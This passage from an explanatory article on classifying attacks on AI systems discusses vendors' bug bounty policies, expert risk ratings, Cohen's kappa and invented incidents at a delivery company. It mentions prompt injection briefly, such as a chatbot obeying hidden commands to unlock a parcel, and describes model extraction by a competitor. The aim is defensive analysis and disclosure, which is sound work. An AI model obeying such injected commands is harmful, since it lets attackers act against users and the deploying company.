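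Vendors were also reluctant to accept reports about model output. Harmful or insecure output was in scope in ten of 22 mentions, and false answers were in scope in one of seven. In excluding AI vulnerabilities, eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five mentioned results that testers can't reproduce reliably, four cited low risk, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. OpenAI, for example, argued that problems with a model's safety aren't separate bugs that it can fix directly, and directed such reports to another channel.

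Some policies make exceptions for serious consequences. One accepts certain flaws only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. Such a rule would cover a message that makes the delivery company's chatbot unlock a stranger's parcel, but not one that makes it insult the sender, even though both might exploit the same weakness in the model. Someone who reports a flaw therefore needs to describe what an attacker could do with it, because just calling it "model-based" may not persuade the vendor to look.

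Knowing where a flaw is does help people decide whom to tell. Piao and colleagues note that many AI products rely on a model from another company, and that researchers may not know which company should receive a report. If the chatbot has permission to open any lid, the delivery company can restrict that permission. If the model obeys commands hidden in customers' messages, its developer also needs to know, because other products that use the model may have the same weakness. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies that build on another company's model either forward such reports or name the supplier.

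A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still address AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no AI section in its policy but had patched a flaw that let attackers run programs through prompt injection. Vendors may also run private bounties or find flaws through their own testing. The policies are better evidence of how companies classify vulnerabilities in public than of how well they fix them.

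### What experts expect

Past incidents provide little evidence about harms that are rare or haven't happened yet. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the five years from late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their ratings.

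The experts rated five risks as most severe: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They thought weapons and cyberattacks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. They considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

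Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as summaries of expert opinion, not measured frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions of harm could move some risks across the 10% line. The entry for weapons and cyberattacks also concerns people who use AI to harm others, so it includes an attacker who writes malware with a chatbot, even if the malware never affects an AI system. The high rating is a reason to take AI-assisted attackers seriously, but it doesn't help the delivery company choose between protecting its training data and its signal reader.

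### Would two people choose the same labels?

Incident counts are reliable only if different people would sort the incidents in roughly the same way. The simplest check is to have two analysts label the same cases separately and count how often they agree. But some agreement will occur by luck, especially if both use one label often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

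Suppose two analysts label 100 incidents and agree on 70. The first calls 50 incidents environmental, 25 data-based and 25 model-based. The second calls 60 environmental, 20 data-based and 20 model-based. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 40% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, which means their agreement was halfway between chance and perfect.

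A very broad category can make agreement look better than it is. If both analysts called 90% of incidents environmental and put 5% in each of the other two categories, they would agree 81.5% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.19, because most of the agreement would come from putting nearly everything in the same category. Dividing "environmental" into sensors, software, connected content and people would make the test harder and the result more informative.

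Radanliev and colleagues report a high kappa of 0.87, and Piao and colleagues report 0.816, but neither figure measures how well people would agree when classifying incidents. In the first study, two reviewers coded research papers, and in the second, two people coded 100 passages from companies' policies. Both kinds of text usually make their subject clear. For example, the title or summary of a paper on data poisoning usually mentions it. An incident report may instead be a journalist's account of a robot that crossed at the wrong time, written before anyone knew why.

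Published schemes classify the same attacks differently, which gives some reason for doubt. Muhammad and colleagues put prompt injection and data poisoning under input and data, while Piao and colleagues put both under AI models. Model extraction falls under access control in the first scheme and AI models in the second. Each team may have applied its own definitions consistently, so kappa, which measures agreement between people using the same categories, wouldn't capture this difference. But anyone combining the two teams' counts would have to sort the cases again.

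Two pairs of analysts could test the rule of asking which single change would have stopped an attack. One pair would label 50 incident reports using only the category names, and the other would first write down the change that would have stopped each attack. If the rule works, the second pair should agree with each other more, as measured by kappa. Because a backdoor can be both data-based and model-based, the analysts should answer yes or no for each category instead of choosing one. They should also be able to answer "unknown", since many reports don't contain enough detail to identify a repair.

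### Three invented cases

Incident counts can't show whether a label would have helped anyone respond. Three invented cases at the delivery company give some idea, although two of them barely involve a model.

| Event | Vulnerability | Channel | Was a model the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders read salary records through a supplier's software | Environmental (software) | Digital | No |
| An employee hides a recording device in a meeting room | Environmental (people), if any | Physical | Probably not |
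| A competitor trains its own model on the answers of the company's chatbot | Model-based | Digital | Yes |

Suppose the intruders exploit a flaw in payroll software that the delivery company rents from a supplier. Labeling the attack "digital" and the vulnerability "environmental (software)" would lead the company to assign the response to the staff who manage outside software and decide what it can access. Retraining the company's models would not help. The labels would be the same if the intruders had used AI agents to find the flaw, although defenders might then have less time to react.

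"Physical" is the useful label for the hidden recording device. It suggests searching other rooms and checking who had entered them, which a review of server logs would not cover. "Environmental" is much less useful, because none of its four senses quite fits a meeting room. The closest is "people", since the culprit works for the company. It isn't clear that this is an attack on an AI system. Recorded conversations could help someone plan one, for instance by revealing how a model works, but the same device could record executives at a company that had never used AI.

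The competitor that copies the chatbot is carrying out model extraction, and here the model itself is the target. If the competitor pays for its account like any other customer, people may disagree about whether to call this an attack, but the labels still help the company choose a defense. Stronger passwords would do little, and the company should instead look for groups of accounts that request unusually large numbers of answers. Incident counts are a poor measure of the size of this problem, since a campaign of millions of queries might add only one case to the 12 that Muhammad and colleagues list under model extraction.

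The case would also need the label "social engineering" if the competitor had deceived someone to get its account, for example by posing as a university so that a salesperson would grant it a higher query limit. The delivery company would then have to change how its sales staff check new customers as well as how its software counts their queries.
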